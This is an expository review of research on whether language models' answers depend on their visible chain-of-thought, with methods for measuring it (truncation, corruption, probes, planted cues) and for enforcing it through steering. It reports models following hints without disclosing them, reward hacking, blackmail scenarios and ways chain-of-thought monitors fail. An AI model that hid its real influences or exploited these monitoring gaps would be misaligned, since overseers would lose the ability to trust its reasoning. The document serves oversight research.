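# Making a language model's answers depend on its visible reasoning

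## What it means for an answer to depend on visible reasoning

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, many current models write out their working before answering, often at far greater length than the answer. Researchers call this working a chain of thought; *visible reasoning* is a plainer name for it. Writing it out raises accuracy on hard problems. Because it is in ordinary language, people have also begun to read it, or to have a second model read it, to find out why the first model answered as it did.

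That second use assumes that the model's answer depends on its visible reasoning, which it may not. A model can write a page of sound reasoning and then give the same answer it would have given without any. The way a model generates text is the first factor in whether its answer depends on the reasoning and what would make it do so.

### How a model writes, and what it can draw on

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each possible next token based on the tokens so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Nearly all large models compute these probabilities with a transformer, a stack of layers in which each layer turns the numbers from the layer below into new ones. These numbers are the model's *activations*, and every token has its own set at every layer.

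*Attention* lets a layer working on one token collect information from earlier tokens. Each earlier token has a key, which the layer compares with the current token, and a value, which contains the information to collect. The layer blends the values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match best. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the model stores them in the KV cache.

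Activations move only up through the layers and forward along the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, points out that a result computed in a high layer can therefore reach the lower layers only as a written token. Because the number of layers is fixed, a calculation with too many sequential steps has to pass through the text, which then serves as working memory. The architecture thus gives a reason to expect answers to depend on visible reasoning, but only for problems that require more sequential steps than the model's layers can perform.

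The architecture does not force a model to base its answer only on the visible reasoning. When the model writes its answer, it can attend to the stored keys and values of the question as well as those of the reasoning. Research on shrinking this cache gives some idea of how much models use the question's entries. *LazyEviction* (2025) reports that tokens stating a problem's initial conditions lose attention for a while and regain it in later steps. *Random Attention* (2026), which compares rules for deleting cache entries, finds that losing the prompt is catastrophic, but randomly deleting parts of the reasoning is not. Neither result isolates the final answer, because the model also needs the question while it reasons. Still, they make it unlikely that the model stops using the question once the reasoning starts.

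Less obviously, an answer can also depend on a stretch of reasoning without depending on its words. When a model writes "9", a reader sees one symbol, but the cache holds long lists of numbers for that symbol at each layer, which the model computed using the question as well as the symbol. Those numbers may contain information about the question, or about a likely answer, that the symbol lacks, and the model can use that information when it answers.

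### The causal graph

The question, the reasoning and the answer can be drawn as three points joined by arrows. One arrow runs from the question to the reasoning, and another from the reasoning to the answer. If these were the only arrows, the question could affect the answer only through the text of the reasoning. But a third arrow, the *direct route*, runs from the question straight to the answer. It stands for any path that bypasses that text, whether through attention to the question itself or through activations stored at the positions of the reasoning tokens.

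Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, put sizes on the arrows. They used causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that splits an effect into the part that runs through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. One of their questions is "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?", with reasoning to the effect that the two gods represent different elements. A variant replaces Vulcan with Neptune, and its reasoning points out that both are gods of the sea. Let Y have two subscripts, the first for the question and the second for the reasoning, with 0 for the original and 1 for the variant, and let Y record whether the answer is correct. Then:

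- direct effect = the average of Y₀₀ − Y₁₀ (the question changes, the reasoning stays);
- indirect effect = the average of Y₀₀ − Y₀₁ (the question stays, the reasoning changes).

A model that takes its answer from the written reasoning should switch to "yes" when the Neptune reasoning appears under the Vulcan question. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, changed its answer only 30% of the time when the researchers gave it altered reasoning. Returning to the question may be sensible when the reasoning is about the wrong god, but the model is then still answering directly from the question, not from the visible reasoning.

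### Four properties that come apart

Suppose someone asks a model for 99² + 99 + 1, an example from *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The model writes "99² is 9,801; adding 99 gives 9,900; adding 1 gives 9,901" and answers 9,901.

This reasoning is *sufficient*, meaning that the answer follows from the text alone, without the question. It may still not be *causally necessary*. Reasoning is causally necessary if the model would not reach the same answer when someone removed or changed it, and a strong model may get to 9,901 without writing anything. A weaker model might be unable to square 99 silently but able to add 100 to a number. If it writes only "99² is 9,801" before answering, that line is necessary but not sufficient, because a reader who can't see the question can't tell that 100 must still be added.

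Yu and colleagues use "sufficient" more loosely. They measure the probability that inserting the reasoning would turn a wrong answer into a right one while the question is still available to the model. The weaker model's single line could be sufficient by that standard. Closing the direct route from question to answer requires the stricter sense, because a model can still use that route if the reasoning is sufficient only alongside the question.

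Whether a model needs visible reasoning depends on both the model and the task. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) measured this need in eleven models by subtracting each model's accuracy when it had to answer at once from its accuracy with reasoning. Most of the models needed written steps for multi-digit multiplication. Without them, GPT-5.5 lost 44 to 56 percentage points, while Claude Opus 4.8 lost at most 12. gpt-oss-120b needed written reasoning to solve deductive puzzles that most models solved without it. A finding that a task requires visible reasoning may therefore not hold for the next model.

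The definition of necessity also has two parts, removal and change, which can give different results. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that reasoning tokens are best understood as computational state that the model keeps outside itself, and that their meaning to a human reader can be incidental to that function. In the arithmetic case, a model might need the extra tokens and the computation that goes with them, but not the figure 9,801. Deleting the line would then make the answer wrong, while changing the figure to 9,701 would not affect the answer.

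*Disclosure* is a separate property: the reasoning reports what influenced the answer, whether or not the model computed the answer through the text. For example, a prompt might include a *cue*, a planted hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is 9,991". If the model answers 9,991 and its reasoning mentions the professor, the reasoning discloses the cue's influence. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train models to disclose such influences without training them to rely on cues less. A trained model may defer to professors as much as before, as long as its reasoning reports that influence when it is present and not when it is absent.

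Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) show in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that a model may need its reasoning to reach an answer even though the reasoning omits factors that influenced that answer. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, patient records to sort into ten thyroid conditions, and kept the cases where its chance of the correct diagnosis without reasoning was under 1%. Then they deleted one attribute from the record and measured how much less often the model got the diagnosis right. If it succeeds 50 times in 100 with the attribute and 40 times without, at least 10 of the 50 successes, or 20%, depended on the attribute. By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never presented either as a factor.

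One possible explanation is that the model used its reasoning for something else, such as converting laboratory values into familiar units, and added the patient's sex in a single step at the end. Bürger and colleagues tested this by inserting the attribute at the point where the answer had settled, while holding fixed the reasoning so far and its stored internal state. This produced only about 7% of the attribute's total effect on the answer for sex, and 14% for the thyroxine field, so most of the influence ran through the stretch of reasoning. Because the experiment froze the choice of words and the activations behind them together, it can't show which of the two carried the influence. The researchers expect an influence that takes up many consecutive steps of computation to show in the text, but they have not yet tested this.

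Models also sometimes disclose a cue when they don't need to write about it to use it. Dhoot and colleagues gave models encoded cues, and even models that could decode a cue silently usually mentioned it in their reasoning. The rate of following a cue without mentioning it was at most 30% for every combination of model and encoding. Models were less open about plain cues, which put the answer in the question's metadata, and often followed these without mentioning them. Nobody had told the models to conceal anything, so this openness is a habit that later training could remove.

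Reasoning is *faithful* when it correctly reflects how the model reached its answer. For a single step to be faithful, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) require in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that the activations encode the step's content and that this encoding contribute causally to the output. Reasoning can therefore be correct and sufficient but still unfaithful, as it would be if a model multiplied 99 by 100 internally and added 1, but then wrote out the longer sum.

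*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) shows that the reasoning a model writes does not always match its internal computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one internal path estimates the rough size of the sum while another determines the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1. It gave that explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have caused the answer, but the researchers also found mismatches in reasoning written beforehand. When asked for the cosine of a large number, the model wrote as if it had run a calculation, but they found no trace of one. When the prompt hinted at an answer, the model sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to it. For the square root of 0.64, the internal computation did contain the step that the text described.

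Papers in this literature use the word "faithful" in different senses. Paul and colleagues use it for how reliably a model uses its reasoning steps to arrive at a correct answer, which is closer to necessity. Hase and Potts call reasoning faithful when a second model can use it to predict the first model's answer to an altered question. A method that raises faithfulness in one sense may not raise it in another.

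### Why people want dependence

Models that exploit a flaw in a test or follow a malicious instruction have often said so in their reasoning; Korbak and colleagues quote "Let's hack". They give two reasons to hope that this continues. A model needs to write down its reasoning on some tasks, and tends to do so on others even when it doesn't need to. The first reason is stronger, so one might want to make models need written reasoning on tasks where they naturally don't.

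*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) makes the argument exact by comparing the best possible monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning with the best possible monitor that reads only the prompt. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning and Y the property of the answer that the monitor is trying to detect, such as whether some code cheats its tests. Reading the reasoning improves accuracy by at most √(2·I(Y; Z | X)), where I is the mutual information, the amount that Z reveals about Y to someone who already has X. If the reasoning carries no information about the answer, the gain is zero. The gain can also be zero when the reasoning does carry information about the answer, if none of that information is about Y.

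Visible reasoning can be informative about an answer even when the answer does not depend on it. *Post-hoc reasoning*, which a model writes after it has in effect settled on its answer, can match that answer perfectly and let a reader predict it. But the reader cannot be sure that the stated grounds were the real ones, or that correcting a mistake in the text would have corrected the answer.

Even when an answer depends on the visible reasoning, a monitor can still misjudge that reasoning. Li and colleagues asked a jury of three language models to grade other models' analyses of security flaws in code, giving the jury both the code and the reference answer. The jury's grades for DeepSeek-14B's analyses were exactly right 42% of the time, while passing every analysis would have scored 53%.

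### Ways to enforce it, and what has to be settled

Training that rewards only correct final answers gives the same reward whether or not the model used its visible reasoning to reach them. Making answers depend on that reasoning more than the task requires therefore requires a further measure. Designers can add a *steering vector*, a direction in the space of activations that shifts the model's behaviour, while the model writes. They can use a *text bottleneck*, in which the model answers from the reasoning alone, with the question hidden. They can also limit how much the model computes between one written token and the next, so that more problems need writing down. Or they can change what training rewards, by penalising answers that stay the same when the reasoning changes, or by rewarding reasoning that reveals what drove the answer.

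Making an answer depend on visible reasoning works only if no *side channel* remains. A side channel is a hidden way for information to reach the answer, either around the text or inside it. For example, even if a model can't see the question when it answers, its reasoning might encode the answer in an odd choice of words. Similar leaks are known to occur in concept bottleneck models, networks that must first predict human-named concepts and then base their answer on those predictions.

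The *capability cost* is the accuracy a model loses, or the extra computation it uses, when its answer has to go through the written reasoning. We should expect some loss, because the direct route from question to answer often carries information that makes answers right. The weaker model that wrote only "99² is 9,801" answered correctly as long as it could look back at the question. If the question is hidden, the model will get the sum wrong until it learns to write more down.

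## Measuring the dependence before changing anything

Before trying to make a model's answers depend on its visible reasoning, researchers need to know how far they already do. Most of the tests in use are based on those in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Each test is an *intervention*, which means it deliberately changes one part of a system, here the text between the question and the answer, to see what effect this has. Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's reasoning averaged four sentences, far less than current models write, so we can infer little about today's models from their figures. Later researchers have kept the test designs, however.

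### Answering without reasoning

The easiest test to run compares a model's accuracy with and without reasoning. When Dhoot and colleagues ran it, reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43% on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. On easy school science questions, accuracy was about 96% either way.

A model's answers can still depend on its reasoning when the reasoning barely improves accuracy, so it helps to count changed answers as well as lost accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a civil service exam, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, but cutting it short changed the answer more often than on any other set except AQuA. Measured by changed answers, a 13-billion-parameter model depended on its reasoning more than the 175-billion-parameter one did on seven of the eight sets, probably because the larger model could more often answer without reasoning.

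The test works only if the model answers straight away. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave open models problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with the reasoning left out. When the models could write freely, DeepSeek-V3.1 got 46% right and OLMo-3.1-32B got 28%. When the researchers made the response begin with "Thus, the answer is", both scored zero. The models had been working out the problems in the space meant for the answer, and anyone who missed this would have badly underestimated how much they depended on written reasoning.

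The rest of the prompt also affects the result of removing a model's reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, removed the reasoning of five small models in two ways. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 83% on logic puzzles with reasoning and 72% when the prompt asked for only the answer and its worked examples contained no reasoning. But when the researchers kept the reasoning in the examples and replaced the model's own reasoning with an ellipsis, none of 50 originally correct answers changed. They suspect that the examples still showed the model how to approach the puzzles.

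If accuracy falls when the model answers at once, the model needed to write something first, but perhaps only for the extra computation. Lanham and colleagues tested this by replacing the reasoning with rows of dots, which gave no gain in accuracy over answering at once. Extra tokens alone therefore didn't help their model, but they may help others. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which transformers did well on demanding tasks with meaningless filler.

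### Looking for the answer before the reasoning starts

If accuracy doesn't fall, the model can answer without reasoning, but it might still use the reasoning when it's available. To find out whether an answer is already present before the reasoning begins, researchers train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts something from a model's activations.

Cox and colleagues recorded the model's activations at the last token before the reasoning, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". For each of four yes-or-no tasks, they averaged the activations over the training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in activation space. On new questions, they predicted the final answer from how closely the activations lined up with this direction. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly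 chosen "yes" case ranks above a randomly chosen "no" case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The AUC was above 0.98 in all five models for spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour. It ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 for judging whether statements about sport were plausible, and from 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. Reasoning also improved accuracy most on logical deduction, as we would expect if the models worked out those answers while writing.

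A probe can predict the answer well even if the model hasn't settled on one. It might detect something about the question, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima, that would lead honest reasoning to the same answer. So the researchers also used the probe's direction as a steering vector, adding it to the activations at every token the model wrote. This often flipped correct answers, usually far more often than a random direction of the same length did. Random directions also flipped some answers, but the rate levelled off at around half, as it would if the model were confused and guessing.

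In the text accompanying the flipped answers, one steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and reasoned from there. Another correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then called that claim implausible. Its answer changed but its stated grounds did not, which suggests that steering affected the answer directly rather than through the reasoning. But the researchers kept steering while the model wrote its answer, so the steering may have changed the answer word itself. Many flips also came with a general breakdown in reasoning. In a sample of 200 steered responses, a judge model found that 108 had both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow.

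The results were weaker for gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI trained to reason at length. The probe did worse on every task except anachronisms, and even there steering flipped hardly more answers than a random direction. Cox and colleagues suggest that such training makes the answer depend more on the reasoning tokens. That would be good news for anyone who wants dependence, but it rests on one model, and the steering method may simply not suit it. (Steering can also make models disclose more, which is a separate use.)

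### Cutting the reasoning short

Truncation locates the point at which the answer stops changing. The researcher keeps the first sentence of the reasoning and makes the model answer, then keeps the first two, and so on. *LIFT* (2025) defines the effect of cutting from step i onwards as

log p(a | q, r₁, …, rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁),

where q is the question, r₁ to rₙ are the steps and a is the answer. If the probability of the answer is 0.8 with all the steps and 0.2 with only the early ones, the effect is log 4, or about 1.4. An effect near zero means the early steps had already fixed the answer.

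Lanham and colleagues shortened a model's reasoning and counted how often the model still gave the same answer as it did with the full text. Reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, and more than 60% of the time on AQuA.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) applied truncation to three newer reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B, on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science. They kept only cases in which the model was wrong without reasoning and became much more confident with it. In most of these cases, confidence rose abruptly rather than gradually. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, the largest gain from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. They call the sentence that produces the largest gain the *commitment boundary*.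 Gemma often reached it after only 13–23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

The models kept writing after the boundary, but their answers hardly changed. Much of this later text reads like careful checking. Sentences opening with "wait" or "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it, so a reader can't tell from the wording whether the answer might still change.

Finding the boundary by truncation takes one run per sentence. The researchers therefore trained a probe to recognise from the activations when the model had settled on an answer, and stopped the reasoning there. They report cutting the reasoning by up to 55% with negligible loss of accuracy, but the 55% comes from the most favourable cases. In one of these, Gemma on MATH-500, the probe fired too early 16% of the time and missed the boundary altogether 25% of the time. With gpt-oss-20b on the same problems,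 a cautious setting saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy, while a less cautious one saved 39% and kept 89%. On logic puzzles, stopping early saved only 6% of the tokens and lowered the same model's accuracy from 97% to 86%.

As a further check, Scalena and colleagues altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME problems. When they changed a fifth of the numbers before the boundary, 61% of answers stayed the same, compared with 95% when they changed a fifth of those after it. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%. The comparison is slightly uneven because the model still had the unaltered early part in its context when the late part was wrong. Changing half the late numbers also changed 28% of answers, so different text after the boundary could still change an answer that the model's own later text had not.

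If cutting the end of the reasoning changes the answer, the end may have contributed an argument, or it may only have stated the result, since models nearly always write the answer in their last few sentences. If the cut doesn't change the answer, the part removed was unnecessary, but the reasoning as a whole isn't necessarily post-hoc. For example, gpt-oss-20b typically needed about half of its reasoning.

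### Removing one step at a time

Truncation removes a step together with everything after it. To measure steps separately, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, developed a method called AttriCoT. It deletes each part of the question and each reasoning step in turn, holds the rest of the text fixed, and records how probable the model then finds every later step and the answer. A linear model turns these readings into scores:

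log-probability of step t = γₜ + the sum of αₛₜ over the question parts present + the sum of βᵤₜ over the earlier steps present + error.

Here αₛₜ is the importance of question part s to step t, and βᵤₜ is the importance of earlier step u to step t. Deleting one part measures its importance to every later step, so a text with 50 parts needs only about 50 passes through the model.

The researchers tested AttriCoT's scores on four reasoning models and five datasets by deleting the top-ranked parts of the reasoning and measuring how far the probability of later text fell. It fell further with AttriCoT's rankings than with those of the closest rival method, Thought Anchors, in 19 of the 20 combinations. Asking the reasoning model to rank its own steps worked much worse. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics, the model's own rankings scored less than half as high as AttriCoT's.

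AttriCoT also gives some evidence on the direct route. The question's importance relative to earlier steps fell as the reasoning began, then rose again and peaked between about 50% and 80% of the way through. Wei and colleagues think the models were going back to the question to check an answer they had reached, but have not yet tested this explanation.

An important step can get a low score. If a model writes "9,801" in two places, deleting either one leaves the other, so both get low scores even if the answer depends on the figure. Wei and colleagues also tried removing pairs of parts, which improved the rankings only slightly, but a linear model can't represent cases where either part would be enough on its own. Deleting a step that scores highly for its effect on the answer may also leave the answer unchanged, because the answer's probability can fall a long way before another answer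 overtakes it.

### Corrupting the reasoning

A researcher can also introduce a mistake into the reasoning instead of removing text. Lanham and colleagues had a model rewrite one sentence of the reasoning to include a mistake, let the original model continue from there, and then asked for the answer. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. The altered sentence said 20% instead of 24%. The model went on to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. On all eight question sets, answers changed more in this test than in the truncation test.

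When corrupted reasoning changes the answer, the model is using the text it was given, but it may not need it. Cox and colleagues replaced correct reasoning with a lightly edited version that implied the opposite answer without stating it. On the anachronisms task, this changed 52–78% of the answers, depending on the model, while replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed only 2–14%, so the models seldom needed the reasoning to reach their original answers. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B on sports statements, removal had the larger effect, changing 32% of answers compared with 16% for corruption.

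Yu and colleagues put such comparisons into the language of probability, adapting definitions from causal theory that *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) sets out. Let A(S) be the model's answer to a question when someone sets its reasoning to S, let S′ be the altered or missing reasoning, and let y be the correct answer. Then:

- the probability of necessity, PN = P(A(S′) ≠ y | A(S) = y), is the chance that a right answer would have been wrong with S′ in place of S;
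- the probability of sufficiency, PS = P(A(S) = y | A(S′) ≠ y), is the chance that a wrong answer would have been right with S in place of S′;
- the probability of necessity and sufficiency, PNS = P(A(S) = y and A(S′) ≠ y), is the chance that the model is right with S and wrong with S′.

To score a single step, Yu and colleagues keep the steps before it, replace it with one that differs in meaning, and have a model write the rest. They do this k times, starting only from reasoning that gives the right answer. The step's PNS is then one minus the share of altered versions that still succeed. They remove steps that score below a threshold. With Qwen 2.5 72B, this shortened the average solution to a school mathematics problem from 114 tokens to 27, but the average competition solution only from 531 to 523. The scores measure more than dependence, because a second model judges whether each altered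 version is coherent as well as whether it reaches the right answer. A step can therefore count as necessary because the text reads badly without it.

### Why removal and corruption disagree

In a hypothetical example, a model gets 90 of 100 questions right with its reasoning intact, 60 with no reasoning and 82 with corrupted reasoning. That is 30 fewer correct answers when the reasoning is removed and 8 fewer when it is corrupted.

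These totals don't determine the PNS, because some answers may have gone from wrong to right. Without reasoning, the model could have lost 30 of its 90 right answers and gained none, or lost 40 and gained all 10 it had got wrong. Tian and Pearl's general bounds, which *Answering Causal Queries at Layer 3 with DiscoSCMs* (2023) restates, give the same limits. Experimental results alone show that the PNS is at least P(A(S) = y) − P(A(S′) = y) and at most the smaller of P(A(S) = y) and P(A(S′) ≠ y).

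| Invented example | Right answers out of 100 | PNS | PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning intact | 90 | – | – |
| Reasoning removed | 60 | 0.30–0.40 | 33–44% |
| Reasoning corrupted | 82 | 0.08–0.18 | 9–20% |

The researcher can narrow these ranges by comparing the answers question by question, because the model can go through both conditions from the same starting point. If the model samples its tokens at random, the researcher should also run the intact condition twice to see how many answers change by chance.

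The two ranges for PNS don't overlap, and they still wouldn't with more questions if the rates stayed the same. Removal measures how often the model fails without written reasoning, while corruption measures how often it fails with misleading reasoning. The corruption result depends on how misleading the text is and how the model responds to it. A model that followed corrupted text blindly could score far below 60. This one scored 82, so either the damaged text was still useful or the model compensated for the damage.

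The main confound is that the model may notice the error and correct it in writing. Its answer then still depends on visible reasoning, but not on the sentence that the researcher changed. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) separates these open corrections from silent ones, in which the model reaches the right answer without writing anything that identifies the mistake. Only silent recovery suggests that the answer came from something other than the visible reasoning. The 8 lost answers in the example are therefore a poor estimate of dependence until someone has read what the model wrote after the error.

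Edits inserted into a model's reasoning from outside seem especially likely to have little effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied scenarios in which a model might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Inserting handwritten sentences, sentences from other models or the model's own sentences from other contexts barely changed what it did. The model often ignored them or quickly overrode them. Sentences it had generated for that point in the text had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail or reporting. A model may therefore look independent of its reasoning only because the inserted text was unlike what it would have written there.

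*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for models silently repairing their own errors, rather than planted ones, and found no evidence of it except on problems the model had probably seen in training. Silent repair may therefore be largely a response to planted errors. This also matters for training, because some methods reward a model for changing its answer when its reasoning changes.

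Removing or truncating the reasoning also biases the measurement. It gives the model no odd sentence to react to, but the model may be unused to answering immediately, and it loses the computation that went with the missing tokens. The 30 lost answers may therefore overstate how much the model needed the content of its reasoning.

### Reordering the reasoning

A model may also fail on damaged reasoning because a number is missing rather than because the argument no longer holds. Shuffling the reasoning helps distinguish these causes, since it breaks the argument but keeps the content. Chen and colleagues tested three open models this way, giving each its own reasoning in shuffled form and requiring an immediate answer.

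Putting the lines in random order made almost no difference on the AIME problems, where gpt-oss-120b went from 91.3% to 90.9%. Even with every word in random order, the models scored between 62% and 90%. Scrambling the tokens, which breaks up words and numbers, brought gpt-oss-120b down to 3%. With the lines in order but every digit hidden, it scored zero, whereas hiding every letter raised its score to 96%. The model relied on the numbers and mostly didn't need the sentences that explained them.

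One reason is that the reasoning usually contains the answer. When the researchers hid only the correct answer wherever it appeared, gpt-oss-120b still scored 73%, so it could often recover the answer from the other numbers. Seeing the question helped it do this. With both the answer and all letters hidden, it scored 68% with the question in view and 19% without it. With the full reasoning, removing the question lowered the score by only 2 points. The direct route from question to answer therefore mattered much more when the reasoning had gaps, which is another way corruption tests can understate dependence.

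Chen and colleagues also inserted the sentence "Thus answer: 123" up to three times as often as the true answer appeared, and the score stayed at 91%. They conclude that the model doesn't just pick the most frequent candidate, and conjecture that it looks for the answer that fits the other numbers. The model might equally have recognised that the inserted sentence was unrelated to the problem.

If shuffling changes the answer, the model uses the order when it reads the text. If the answer stays the same, the model can answer from the pieces, but the order may still have mattered when it wrote them, because the models in these experiments wrote the reasoning in its normal order before it was shuffled. The result also depends on the subject. The paper's summary reports a loss of under half a point from shuffling lines, but on programming problems its results show losses of 2 to 10 points, and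 shuffling words lowered OLMo's score from 56% to under 1%.

### Swapping in reasoning for an altered question

The earlier test with Poseidon and Vulcan inserted sound reasoning from a different question. This has an advantage over corrupting the reasoning, because the inserted text contains no internal error for the model to repair. It also makes the two routes lead to different answers, one from the question and the other from the inserted reasoning.

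*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) measured this dependence in a robot control model that writes out its reasoning before acting. With a correct instruction, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. When the instruction was corrupted and the model generated its reasoning from it, success fell to 11.5%. When the researchers kept the corrupted instruction but inserted the reasoning from the correct one, success rose to 59.3%, recovering 48 of the 86 percentage points lost. They had predicted a shortfall of only 5 to 15 points, but it was 38, which suggests that the instruction was also affecting the robot's actions directly.

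A model can pass this test by copying phrases from the reasoning without following the argument. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) replaced only the reasoning of a navigation model, leaving its images and instructions alone, and the F1 score for its decisions, a measure of accuracy, fell from 72% to 12%. But the inserted text often contained phrases such as "turn right", which the model could have repeated. A further intervention to test for copying produced a similar drop, and the researchers conclude that the model was following the reasoning. The effect was much smaller when the model had to plot a path, with the average error rising only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres.

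It is better to keep the conclusion out of the inserted text from the start. In *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that inserts misleading reasoning, the text for logic problems must not name an option, use words like "therefore" or say whether the statement is true, and it must stop one step short of the conclusion. If the answer still changes, the model has at least taken that last step itself. Even then, the test shows that inserted reasoning can determine the answer, but not that the model would have needed its own reasoning to answer.

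### Planting a cue

Unlike the tests so far, which change the reasoning, a cue test changes the prompt and lets the model write its own reasoning. The researcher asks each question with and without a hint at a particular answer, picks out the cases where the hint changed the answer, and checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Lanham and colleagues describe an early version by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who put biased examples in the prompt. The models gave answers that fitted the bias but explained them on other grounds. According to Cox and colleagues' summary of *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), models revealed that they had used a hint in fewer than 20% of samples.

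A model that follows a cue without mentioning it has failed to disclose an influence, but the omission doesn't show how the cue affected the answer. The cue might have changed the answer directly, or it might have led the model to choose different reasoning steps, each of which it then used to reach the answer. Both are also possible when the model does mention the cue.

Combining the hint with the first test gives some indication of how the hint affects the answer. If the model follows the hint just as often when it has to answer at once, the hint can affect the answer directly, without written reasoning. If the model follows the hint only after reasoning, the influence probably passes through the reasoning, though it may be in the activations and not in the words.

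## Steering activations while the model reasons

Researchers can sometimes get a model to mention a cue that it would otherwise have followed without saying so. They add a steering vector to the model's activations while it writes, which requires no retraining. Cox and colleagues used such vectors to flip answers that a model had already settled on, but here the aim is to change what the model reports. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, point out that steering avoids a risk of training for disclosure, because it changes the model only while it runs. Training can teach a model to leave revealing steps out of its reasoning, even when it rewards only the final answer.

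### Building the vector and adding it

The usual recipe starts from the model's own responses. A researcher adds a cue to a few hundred questions, lets the model answer them, and has a second model sort the responses by whether the reasoning mentions the cue. At a given layer, the researcher averages the activations over all the tokens of each response, and then averages the results within each group. The steering vector v is the difference between the groups:

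v = mean activation when the reasoning mentions the cue − mean activation when it doesn't.

Features that both groups share, such as question format, mostly cancel out, but the vector still includes features that merely accompany mentioning the cue, such as longer reasoning, so adding it may change those too.

Each layer gives a different vector, so the researcher has to choose one. Nguyen and colleagues trained a probe at every layer to predict whether the reasoning mentioned the cue, and steered at the layer whose probe did best on held-out questions. They concede that this is a weak criterion. The probes had more dimensions than training examples, so they fitted the training data perfectly at every layer, and a good probe score did not predict that steering would work.

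The researcher then scales v to length 1, multiplies it by a strength α, and adds it at every token the model generates:

hₜ ← hₜ + α · v / ‖v‖.

Here hₜ is the model's residual stream at token t, the running total to which each layer adds its output, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. Real vectors have thousands of entries, but if v were just (0.3, 0.4), its length would be 0.5, and steering with α = 5 would add (3, 4) to hₜ at each token.

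Nguyen and colleagues compared this recipe with three others. One replaces the model's responses with templates that either mention the cue or omit it, which avoids generating and labelling responses. The other two adjust v step by step until the steered model assigns high probability to target sentences. The targets in one version mention the particular cue, while the other version uses a single general-purpose sentence stating an intention to consider the hints in the problem.

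### Results in three models

The study covered three small open models, Gemma-3 4B, Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B. The questions came from BBH (hard reasoning tasks), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MMLU (exam questions from many subjects). Each of the four cues pointed to a wrong option: a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, a piece of grading code, and a tip from unauthorised access to the system. Nguyen and colleagues tried all four cues on GPQA but only the professor's opinion on BBH and MMLU. Each combination had between 129 and 165 test questions.

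A judge model recorded whether the reasoning mentioned the cue at all, which the researchers call acknowledgment. They counted a response as using the cue if its final answer was the cued option. *Hidden cue use* is the share of those responses that never mention the cue. A model could pick the cued option by coincidence, but 76–87% of all wrong answers were the cued option, compared with the roughly one third expected from ordinary mistakes on a four-option question.

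Steering reliably raised acknowledgment only in Gemma-3 12B. In the other two models, acknowledgment on GPQA moved by about one percentage point when the researchers pooled the four cues. Even in Gemma-3 12B the gain varied widely. With the professor cue, using vectors from the usual recipe at α = 5, it looked like this:

| Questions | Newly mentioned the cue | Stopped mentioning it | Net change (points) | Hidden cue use |
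|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 29% | 3% | +26 | 31% → 5% |
| BBH | 13% | 3% | +10 | 33% → 23% |
| GPQA | 22% | 16% | +6 | 39% → 37% |

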